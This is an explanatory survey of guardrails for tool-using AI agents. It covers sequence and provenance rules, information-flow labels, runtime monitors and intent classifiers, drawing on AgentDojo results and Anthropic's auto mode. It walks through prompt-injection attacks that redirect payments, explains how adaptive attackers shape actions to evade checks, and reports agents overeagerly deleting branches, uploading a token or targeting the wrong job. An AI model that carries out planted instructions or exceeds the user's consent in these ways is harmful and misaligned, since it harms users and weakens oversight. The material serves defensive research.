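# Rules on action sequences and checks on intent as safeguards for AI agents

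## What a guardrail sees and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that read mail, search files, run commands or send money. An agent's mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's because an action such as a wrong bank transfer often can't be corrected afterwards. Developers therefore add guardrails, which are checks outside the agent that allow a proposed action, block it, or escalate it to a person for a decision before it runs.

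Guardrails come in two main kinds. A structural rule restricts actions based on their type, arguments, order or data origin, regardless of their purpose. For example, it might block any payment above a set amount from leaving an account. An intent check, usually done by a second language model, assesses whether an action serves what the user asked for or authorised. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules are strict but inflexible and take a lot of human effort to write, while large models generalise better but add cost and delay.

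### The agent loop and the guardrail's place in it

A run starts with a request from the user. The model receives the request and a list of tools, and replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a tool's name and a set of arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, executes the call and appends the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The trace is the recorded sequence of user messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. A guardrail takes some part of the trace as input.

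All of this reaches the model as text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the main security problem of agents to the lack of a formal way for a language model to tell instructions from data. If someone plants an instruction in an email, the agent may carry it out as though the user had written it. Planting instructions in content the agent reads, in order to redirect its actions, is called indirect prompt injection.

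A guardrail runs after the model proposes an action and before the harness executes it. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) receive the agent's plan and the proposed call and return a pass, a block or corrective feedback, such as a note that the call lacks a user ID. The agent can revise the call and try again. After a set number of failures, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends the whole history to a person.

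A call with a missing user ID is malformed, but a well-formed call can still be forbidden. *LEANGUARD* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that change orders and issue refunds. Whether a call is permissible may depend on the state of the records, earlier actions, or whether the agent has already attempted the operation. For example, a call to refund the same order a second time looks just like the first call.

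Guardrails can also run at other points in the loop. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes one that intercepts user input, tool results and the agent's responses as well as tool calls. A filter on tool results is meant to catch a planted instruction before the model reads it. If that filter fails, a check on tool calls can still prevent the harm.

No guardrail can judge an action that does not pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which ones a guardrail covers from each position in use. A gateway, which relays traffic between the agent and its tool servers, reads the full content of each request but covers only that traffic. A check inside the harness covers more, but it can inspect only the command that starts a background process, not what that process does later. Five of the 15 routes bypass every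 guardrail outside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls files, processes and network connections. A monitor in the kernel could cover nearly all the routes, but its records contain file paths and network addresses and do not identify the tool or the session. Toyoda and colleagues ran only four of the routes, including one of those five, and derived the other results from the designs. They add that a guardrail may still misjudge an action it covers.

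### Two payments with the same three calls

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), a study that replays recorded runs, compares two banking runs. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the invoice run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the lookup returns the supplier's account among the user's past counterparties, and the money goes to that account. In the planted-email run, the inbox holds an attacker's instruction to pay a difference for March. The lookup returns the same history, but the money goes to an account number that appears only in the email. Suppose the user asked the agent both times to pay what they owed the supplier.

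The two kinds of structural rule that matter here are sequence rules, whose verdicts depend on which actions came earlier in the trace, and provenance rules, whose verdicts depend on where a value in the call came from, in this case the payee's account number.

| Check | What it reads | Invoice run | Planted-email run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on type: no transfers | Name of the call | Blocks | Blocks |
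| Sequence rule: no transfer without an earlier lookup | Names of this call and earlier calls | Allows | Allows |
| Provenance rule: the payee must come from the transaction history | Payee and lookup results | Allows | Blocks |
| Intent check without tool results | User's request and the calls | Cannot tell the runs apart | Cannot tell the runs apart |
| Intent check with tool results | The whole trace, planted email included | Probably allows | Blocks, unless the email misleads it |

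The runs contain the same calls in the same order, so a rule that checks only the calls and their order cannot distinguish them. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools required for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. Restricting the agent to those tools cannot prevent the attack in these cases.

An intent check does not necessarily do better. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer. A model reads the original instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, then classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. It is hard to choose what else such a model should read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check for a coding agent. The check reads only the user's messages and the agent's calls, which keeps planted text away from it. Anthropic acknowledges that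 if the user never named an item, the check cannot determine whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. The payee's account number is such an item.

An unknown payee is not proof of theft either. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa et al., 2025) reproduces a run in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a text file. The file contains the biller's account number and a planted instruction, and the agent sends 98.70 to the biller for a car rental and 0.01 to the attacker. Neither account appears in the transaction history, so a rule that trusts only past counterparties blocks both payments, while a rule that trusts any account number in the bill allows both. Telling the payments apart requires information about what the user wanted paid. That information is only in the bill, so a guardrail has to read the bill, including the planted instruction.

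How much the user's request helps an intent check depends on its wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into three groups. In the first, the user states the action and all its details. In the second, the user states the action but leaves some details to the content that the agent reads, as with the bill. In the third and least precise group, the user names no action and defers to whatever the content says. Injections succeed far more often on requests in this last group, which also give an intent check the least to compare an action with. According to Ma and colleagues, typical use leans towards the less precise wordings.

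### Causes of dangerous actions, and who writes the text

Agents can do damage without any attacker. Examples from Anthropic's internal incident log include an agent that deleted remote branches (versions of a codebase on a shared server), one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and one that tried to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager help, and lists honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model as other causes of damage. These causes differ in who writes the text that a guardrail reads.

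An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. For example, it may respond to a request to "clean up old branches" with a bulk deletion. The user and the agent wrote all the text, and neither meant harm, so the guardrail has to work out how much a vague request permits. The agent's own commentary can mislead the guardrail because it tends to justify the action, so Anthropic withholds it from the check.

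An honest mistake starts from a false belief about what an action will affect. For example, the agent may take a shared resource for a test copy. Again nobody is trying to deceive, but the faulty call looks normal, so rules that check a call's form, like the one that catches a missing user ID, find only the more obvious mistakes.

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider writes part of the tool results, while the user's messages remain trustworthy. The agent still writes the tool calls, but the outsider may have chosen their arguments. Kim and colleagues also describe attacks that contain no instructions, in which the attacker supplies a false value, such as a payment detail, and the agent uses it. A filter that searches for instructions would miss these attacks.

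A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. The model is then the adversary, and it writes every tool call. It can also influence tool results, for instance by writing a file and reading it back. It does not control the user's messages, at least until it delegates work to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instructions as user messages. When Anthropic described auto mode, it had not seen misalignment cause such problems in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

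A fifth case is the hostile user, who asks for harm on purpose. A harmful action then matches the request, so a check that only compares the two will approve it. A guardrail also needs an independent standard for what no user may have the agent do, such as the separate "unsafe" verdict in *OSGuard*. *StepGuard* (2026) draws on AgentHarm, a benchmark whose tasks openly ask for fraud, cybercrime or harassment.

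### Counting errors

A guardrail's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Some studies count whole runs instead of single actions. The benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs in which a guardrail fires at least once. The counts below come from Kekatos and colleagues, who applied five general rules about risky types of action to recorded runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

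| | Guardrail fires | Guardrail stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a successful attack | 1,354 | 577 | 1,931 |
| Harmless runs | 36 | 87 | 123 |

The rules missed 577 of 1,931 attacks (29.9%) and fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The provenance rule on payees, applied only to the banking runs, missed 173 of 576 attacks and fired on 6 of 25 harmless runs (24%). Because there were only 25 harmless banking runs, the 95% confidence interval for that 24% is wide, from 11.5% to 43.4%.

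A guardrail's error rate per action can differ greatly from its error rate per run. A guardrail that wrongly blocks one harmless action in 200 has a false-positive rate of 0.5% per action. If a run contains 50 harmless actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup>, about 22%.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common attacks are. Attacked runs outnumber harmless ones by more than fifteen to one in the table, but they would be much rarer in a working deployment. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, a guardrail with the rates in the table would raise about 70 true alarms and 29,000 false ones in every 100,000 runs.

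### What AgentDojo measures

The runs in the table come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built and many guardrail studies use. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with its own tools and data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions. A user task is an instruction in plain language, such as to pay a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as to send as much money as possible to a given account. In each test, some of the content that the agent will read while working on the user task contains planted text meant to achieve the attacker's goal.

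Debenedetti and colleagues measure success with program code instead of a language model judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. One function checks the agent's answer and the final state of the data to see whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, which *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down into 560 for the workspace, 144 for banking, 140 for travel and 105 for Slack.

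These tests produce three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it still completes the user's task, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker reaches the goal. *SecOPD* points out that an agent can serve both the user and the attacker in one run. This happened with the car rental.

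The benchmark scores have known faults. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found tasks in which the planted text had overwritten the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could succeed. They also found a check that failed an agent for sending an extra message, even when the right message had arrived. After repairs, the utility of an undefended GPT-4o under one standard attack rose from 61% to 72%. Some of the utility loss in older results therefore came from faults in the benchmark rather than from the attacks.

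Figures from different set-ups should also be compared with care. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation in a public collection of model tests, lists an attack success rate for GPT-4o of 47.7% from the original leaderboard and 31.4% from its own run with the same type of attack. For the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two figures are 7.3% and 8.5%.

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of texts can mean only that the guardrail recognises those texts. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a fragile defence that stops any one attack, and they made their benchmark extensible so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. An adaptive attacker, who knows the guardrail and revises the attack to get past it, is a harder test. Structural rules and intent checks should both be judged by what they catch, what they miss, how much work they block and how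 much delay they add, and by whether those results hold against an adaptive attacker.

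## How rules on actions and their order work

Structural rules differ in how much of the trace they use. Some check only a single call. Others check which calls came earlier, compare values between calls, or track where every value came from. A rule that uses more of the trace can distinguish more cases, but it depends more on the trace being complete and accurate.

Any such rule needs a program between the agent and its tools to apply it. In computer security, this program is called a reference monitor. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be malicious. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. A reference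 monitor must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. The ways around guardrails that Toyoda and colleagues listed are failures to check every access.

### Rules on a single call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules each name a tool, an effect (allow or forbid), conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. The conditions can compare numbers, look a value up in a list, or match a text pattern. In their running example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack. One of the resulting rules amounts to this:

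`allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"`

For each proposed tool call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and tests the forbidding rules before the allowing ones. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If none applies, Progent blocks the call. In one example, a rule allows the agent to read emails only if it asks for exactly 20. One of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the agent tries to obey. The policy has no rule that allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason and continues with the user's task, but a rule can also end the run or ask the user.

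Such a policy can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks a shopping agent into preferring one valid product over another. They also exclude attacks that change only the agent's written answer. In the planted-email run from the previous section, the user wants a payment, so the policy has to allow `send_money`. A limit on the amount would reduce the loss, but blocking the theft requires a condition on the payee, and the right payee isn't known until the agent looks it up.

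### Rules on order

To enforce a rule on the order of actions, a monitor must keep track of earlier actions. The simplest way is to use a finite automaton, which has a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and action. If the table has no next state for an action, the monitor blocks it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example "no Send after FileRead", which needs two states, one for before a file is read and one for after.

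| Current state | FileRead | Send | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Move to "file read" | Allow, stay | Allow, stay |
| File read | Allow, stay | Block | Allow, stay |

Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sending messages after it reads a file. If the agent sends a message, reads a file and tries to send the same message again, the monitor allows the first message and blocks the second. A rule on single calls could not do this, because the two calls are identical. The rule on order is meant to prevent leaks, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

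The automaton for the banking rule "no transfer without an earlier lookup" starts in a state that blocks transfers, and a lookup moves it to a state that allows them. A developer can run several automata side by side and block any action that at least one of them rejects. Schneider shows that the combination enforces all the rules at once, so developers can write and check small rules separately.

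Rule languages for agents add conditions on arguments and results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) provides the predicates Before, After and Seq, which can express rules such as requiring an authentication call to succeed before the agent opens a record. *Sapien* (2026) instead describes permitted sequences with regular expressions that can carry values from one call to the next.

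### Rules that compare values over time

The lookup rule fails on the planted-email run because it ignores the payee. Kekatos and colleagues express the missing condition in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. As a requirement on every run, it reads:

□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ⧫ known_payee(p) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every point in the run |
| ∀p | For every payee p |
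| transfer(p) | The agent is now sending money to p |
| → | If the left side holds, the right side must hold too |
| ⧫ | Now or at some earlier point |
| known_payee(p) | The account data names p as a sender or recipient |

The agent may send money only to someone whose name has already appeared in the account data. A monitor can enforce this by adding each sender and recipient in the account data to a set of names, then checking the set before each transfer. The same technique prevents the double refund that *LEANGUARD* describes. The monitor stores each refunded order number and blocks a second refund for the same number.

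The logic can also include time limits. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that allows an export only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. On a log they made up, their monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours.

The formula is only as good as the definition of known_payee. If the monitor accepts any text laid out like a transaction record, an attacker can put such a record in an email. Kekatos and colleagues therefore tightened the definition:

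known(p) ↔ ⧫ ( lookup(t) ∧ ○ result(t, p) )

Here ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ○ means "at the next step". A payee p is known exactly when the agent issued some lookup t and the answer to that lookup contained p. A record in an email does not answer a lookup, so it no longer makes a payee known. An attacker who controls the queried tool, or can forge a matching lookup, can still bypass the rule.

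### Labels that follow the data

The payee rule is a provenance rule for one field of one tool. Information-flow control extends the idea to all data by labeling each value and updating the labels as values are combined. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft agent system that works this way.

FIDES gives data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dana may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a text that draws on both.

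The user's request normally starts out as trusted, and tool results take the labels of the data they contain. Nobody can tell exactly which part of a conversation influenced a language model's output, so the output receives the combined label of everything the model has read. Costa and colleagues then define two rules:

- **Trusted action:** allow a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments carry the label "trusted".
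- **Permitted readers:** allow the agent to send data to a group R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read the data.

The readers rule limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent one. A planted instruction might still make the agent send a message, but the message can't carry data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

The trusted-action rule is much stricter. Once the agent reads an untrusted email, every later call is untrusted, so the rule blocks the legitimate invoice payment as well as the theft. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted results in variables. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. For example, it can forward three emails to a colleague on Slack at the user's request without reading them. The choice of tool and recipient then remains trusted even though the message body is untrusted,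 and a developer can write a rule that accepts this combination.

In FIDES, a quarantined model reads the emails and summarizes them. It has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable. A planted instruction could make the summary wrong or empty, but could not determine the next tool call. Some tasks also require the main model to learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. Because this lets an attacker control only one bit of what the main model reads, a developer may decide to accept the risk.

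The table shows the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Variables recover part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the rules block little and GPT-4o often mishandles the variables. Banking and Slack remain difficult because the right calls depend on the content of the data in over 40% of their tasks, compared with 5% of workspace tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

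Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent without rules and none against any agent with them. But this result depends on nearly perfect labels, because they marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's injections used it. Outside the benchmark, someone has to decide what to trust without knowing where attacks will appear. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if a user pastes hostile text into a request, that text would count as trusted. They also note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted.

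CaMeL, a related system, fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace its design to the dual-LLM pattern. In this pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, which a quarantined model like the one in FIDES reads instead. CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program uses a restricted subset of Python, and CaMeL labels values by provenance and checks those labels at each tool call. An email can therefore supply a payee's account number, but it can't add a second payment to the program. A rule on the payee's provenance can then determine whether the email is an acceptable source for that number.

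Labels can still miss information that leaks through a program's choices. Garby and colleagues describe a case in which CaMeL skips an assignment because a balance is high. The assignment would have marked a variable as secret. Because it never runs, the variable keeps its public label, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. They found another leak in a retry loop outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Each attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, depending on whether a rule blocks it, and the loop allows many attempts. FIDES tracks only direct flows, so an observer might learn something from which tools the agent calls.

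Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that secret or untrusted inputs can't influence outputs that should not depend on them. The proof does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes or exceptions that the program declares. An agent built in this language resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 banking runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

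### From raw calls to events

The automaton above reacts to the events "Send" and "FileRead", but agents produce calls such as `send_email` with a list of arguments. Canonicalisation turns these raw calls into the events a rule refers to.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) shows three versions of a call that sends the same email. One lists the arguments in a different order, and another has an extra space and an empty field. Fatmi's system converts all three to the same text before applying a policy, so these differences can't change the verdict.

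Deciding what a call does is harder. Schneider warned that a rule against sending works only if "Send" covers every way to send a message, including those hidden deep in the system. For a coding agent, that would include any script that can open a network connection. If the definition omits one of them, the automaton doesn't detect the send, so it stays in its current state and the message goes out, even though the rule's logic is correct.

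Kekatos and colleagues classified calls by keywords in the tool's name. For example, names containing "delete" or "purge" count as destructive, and names containing "confirm" or "consent" count as approvals. In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then calls `delete`. Canonicalisation drops the search and the read, leaving an approval followed by a destructive action, so a rule that requires approval before deletion does not flag the run. The run comes from STAC, a collection that contains only attacks, so the rule missed an attack because the tool's name alone counted as proof that someone had approved the deletion.

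Keyword matching can also fail by accident. An early version of the list included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, so the monitor counted ordinary calls as approvals. Correcting this and a related error raised the share of attacks the monitor caught in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can't see future steps or other ways the program might have run. It follows that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

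1. Whether a run complies depends on that run alone.
2. Once a run has violated the policy, no later step can repair it.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The order and payee rules qualify because a transfer to an unknown payee is a violation as soon as the agent attempts it. Basin et al. (2012) also classify history-dependent access rules as safety properties.

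A monitor cannot enforce a requirement that something good eventually happens. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a payment and must deliver. However long the seller waits, delivery could still follow, so the monitor can never declare a violation. It can forbid the seller from doing anything else, but it can't force a delivery. Agent designers face the same problem with rules such as "after a refund, notify the customer". *MENTOR* (2026) treats the end of the run as an action and blocks it while the task is incomplete. This turns the requirement into a safety property, namely that the agent must not finish before it has notified the customer. The agent could still use up its remaining steps without sending the notice.

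Rules on information flow don't meet the first condition. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages after the agent reads a secret. Costa and colleagues considered a full guarantee of this kind too restrictive, so FIDES tracks only direct flows.

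A monitor also can't enforce a safety property if it has no way to stop the violation. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program, so the monitor can't keep the wait within the limit.

A monitor that blocks everything enforces every safety property, so Schneider's result does not measure how much harmless work a rule blocks. The result also does not guarantee that a monitor observes enough to detect the harm that matters.

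### The limit on what a check can distinguish

Any check reads only part of what is going on, and this part is its view. For a rule on order, the view might be the names of the calls so far. If a harmless action and a dangerous one present the same view, the check has to treat them the same way. The definitions of the two error rates then imply a lower limit on the check's errors.

Let P(v) be the share of harmless actions that present view v, and Q(v) the share of dangerous actions that do. Let b(v) be the probability that the check blocks an action with view v. For a fixed rule, b(v) is always 0 or 1. Adding up over all views gives:

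False-positive rate = Σ P(v) b(v)

False-negative rate = 1 − Σ Q(v) b(v)

Sum of the two = 1 − Σ [Q(v) − P(v)] b(v)

The sum is smallest when the check blocks every view that is more common among dangerous actions and allows the rest. The total of Q(v) − P(v) over those blocked views is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no view in common. Therefore:

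False-positive rate + false-negative rate ≥ 1 − TV

Consider an invented example in which a check on payments sees only the names of the calls.

| View | Harmless payments | Dangerous payments |
|---|---|---|
| Read inbox, look up, pay | 60% | 50% |
| Read inbox, pay | 10% | 40% |
| Look up, pay | 30% | 10% |

"Read inbox, pay" is the only sequence more common among the dangerous payments than among the others. The difference is 30 percentage points, so TV is 0.3, and the two error rates of any rule using the same view must add up to at least 70%. A rule that blocks only this sequence achieves this minimum, with 10% false positives and 60% false negatives.

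Canonicalisation can make the limit worse. Suppose it fails to recognise lookups that follow reading the inbox, and so merges the first two rows. The merged row contains 70% of the harmless payments and 90% of the dangerous ones. TV falls to 0.2, and the two error rates must add up to at least 80%. Extra detail can raise TV but never lower it, because a check can ignore any detail it doesn't need.

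The same calculation applies to whole runs. In the recorded banking runs of Kekatos and colleagues, a rule that in effect flagged every financial action missed 20.8% of successful attacks and flagged 44.0% of harmless runs, for a total of 64.8%. The payee rule from the previous section missed 30.0% of successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs, for a total of 54.0%. If these rates are representative despite the small number of harmless runs, the TV for the payee rule's view is at least 0.46. It could be higher, since a better rule might exist for the same view.

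All these figures assume that the attacks stay the same. An attacker who knows what the check reads can choose attacks whose views are distributed like those of harmless actions. TV then falls to 0, and the error rates add up to at least 100%. A check that blocks 5% of harmless actions would miss at least 95% of dangerous ones, which is no better than blocking 5% of all actions at random.

Getting past one particular rule is even easier, because the attacker needs only one view that the rule allows. In the example, an attack that always includes a lookup after reading the inbox gets past the rule every time. The developer could block that sequence too, but this would also block 60% of harmless payments.

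An attacker can't always imitate harmless behaviour and still do harm. Adding a lookup to a theft doesn't hinder it, but to pass the payee rule the attacker must send the money to someone the account has dealt with before. That defeats the purpose of most thefts, unless the thief is one of those people or can corrupt the account data. Rules are therefore most useful when an attacker would have to give something up to pass them. The limit also applies to intent checks. They usually use more information than a structural rule does, but some of it may come from the attacker.

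### Repeatable verdicts, and rules that language models write

Structural rules use only limited information, but they always give the same verdict for the same input. The wording of an email can change an automaton's verdict only by changing the events or values that the automaton receives.

Repeatable verdicts also make decisions easier to audit. For each decision, Fatmi's system records the verdict, the policy version, and fingerprints of the action and the system's state. An auditor can later rerun the action under the same policy and get the same verdict, or run it under a stricter policy to see what that policy would have decided. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds on a laptop. When Fatmi simulated timeouts and shutdowns, the system denied or deferred all 200 actions. The system deliberately does not check whether an action matches anyone's intent, because Fatmi argues that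 doing so would sacrifice these guarantees.

These advantages are weaker when a language model writes the rules. People can't write a new policy by hand for every request, so Progent has a model draft one from the user's message and revise it as the agent learns more. Narisetty and colleagues note that this makes it harder to meet the requirement that people be able to verify a reference monitor. The check on each call is still deterministic, but the policy behind it might be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that a hostile tool result could cause the model to loosen the policy when updating it.

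Progent has two protections against this. First, a model decides whether the policy might need an update before it sees the latest tool result. Second, if the model proposes a new policy, a solver (a program that decides questions of logic) checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In the Slack example, adding the Slack tool after reading Alice's email requires approval, but restricting messages to Alice does not. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow without approval, even if an injection deceives the model that writes the policy.

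The solver can detect that a policy has grown, but not whether the user would want it to. Alice's task list and the planted instruction both arrive in emails, and both lead to requests for new permissions. Whoever approves the change has to judge its purpose, which is what an intent check does. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates required approval, so a person could reasonably review them. But in their main experiments they approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so those results don't measure the protection a careful reviewer would add.

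A rule's inputs can also come from a language model. In *MENTOR*, models translate requirements into temporal logic before the agent runs, and another model labels text from the task and tool outputs during the run. *Sapien* lets a policy have a language model evaluate some conditions. If a planted message causes such a model to make an error, the rule receives false information and can allow a dangerous action even though its logic is correct.

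## How checks on intent work

Intent checks use a model to try to judge whether the user wants an action. A structural rule can detect that a payee is new to an account, but not whether the user wants to pay them. Intent checks differ in what the model reads and what it has to decide, and both affect its errors. Anthropic has described one design at length, the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code.

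### The three tiers of auto mode

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. People who see many such prompts stop reading them, so Anthropic built a mode in which a second model, the classifier, decides instead. Fixed rules decide most cases before they reach the classifier.

| Tier | Actions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, navigating code, anything the user's own rules allow | Run without review |
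| 2 | Edits inside the project folder | Run without review, because version control lets the user inspect them later |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, external tools, new subagents, file changes outside the project | The classifier decides |

The user's own rules can undermine this design. Many users had allowed all shell commands or all Python scripts for convenience. Such broad rules would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier, so auto mode suspends these rules. Narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument the user did not foresee. It offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but this adds delay.

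The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only a yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If this fast stage flags the action, the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the reasoning stage can remove false alarms but can't catch anything that the fast stage let through. Adding the reasoning stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through.

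After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

### How the classifier reads consent

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with slots for what counts as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to make. The default block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on unknown code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. One exception lets the agent install packages the project already lists. The classifier must judge a command by what it would do, even if it looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script.

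The defaults are policy choices, and Anthropic has changed some of them. At first, auto mode blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch. It now allows them in the repository the user is working in, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

An action that matches a block rule may still be what the user asked for. The classifier treats everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass delete, and the classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a cluster and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that call because the job might have belonged to someone else.

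Anthropic now sorts the classifier's rules into an order of precedence:

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user has said.
2. Soft denials block an action unless an exception or the user's explicit request clears it.
3. Exceptions override soft denials.
4. An explicit request overrides any soft denial that remains.

A message counts as explicit approval only if it specifies both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a force-push overwrites the history of a branch on a server, so "You can force-push" is not explicit approval because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission.

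Prohibitions need less detail. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. If the user says to wait for a review, the agent can't lift the ban by concluding that the review has happened. But the classifier finds these prohibitions by rereading the conversation at each check, so a prohibition is lost if Claude Code drops the message that contained it when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a structural deny rule to users who need a firm guarantee.

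### Why the classifier reads so little

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's prose, which tends to justify the action, or the tool results, which may contain planted text. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a more general reason to discount the agent's prose, arguing that an explanation adds no independent evidence if the model already controls the text in which it appears.

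The classifier can often judge an action without seeing the tool results. Suppose the agent reads a file containing instructions to post the project's passwords to a website, and then tries to do so. The classifier never sees the file, but it can still recognize that sending passwords to an outside site conflicts with the user's request. The agent still reads the file, so a separate filter scans tool results and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

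Anthropic compared this choice of inputs with two others. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The result for tool calls alone suggests that the user's messages serve mainly as a source of permission. Without them, the classifier has fewer reasons to allow an action because it can't find consent. But the messages can also lead it to infer consent that the user never gave. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a related remark as approval. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and its set contains only 52 real overeager actions, so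 the differences between the three versions could be imprecise.

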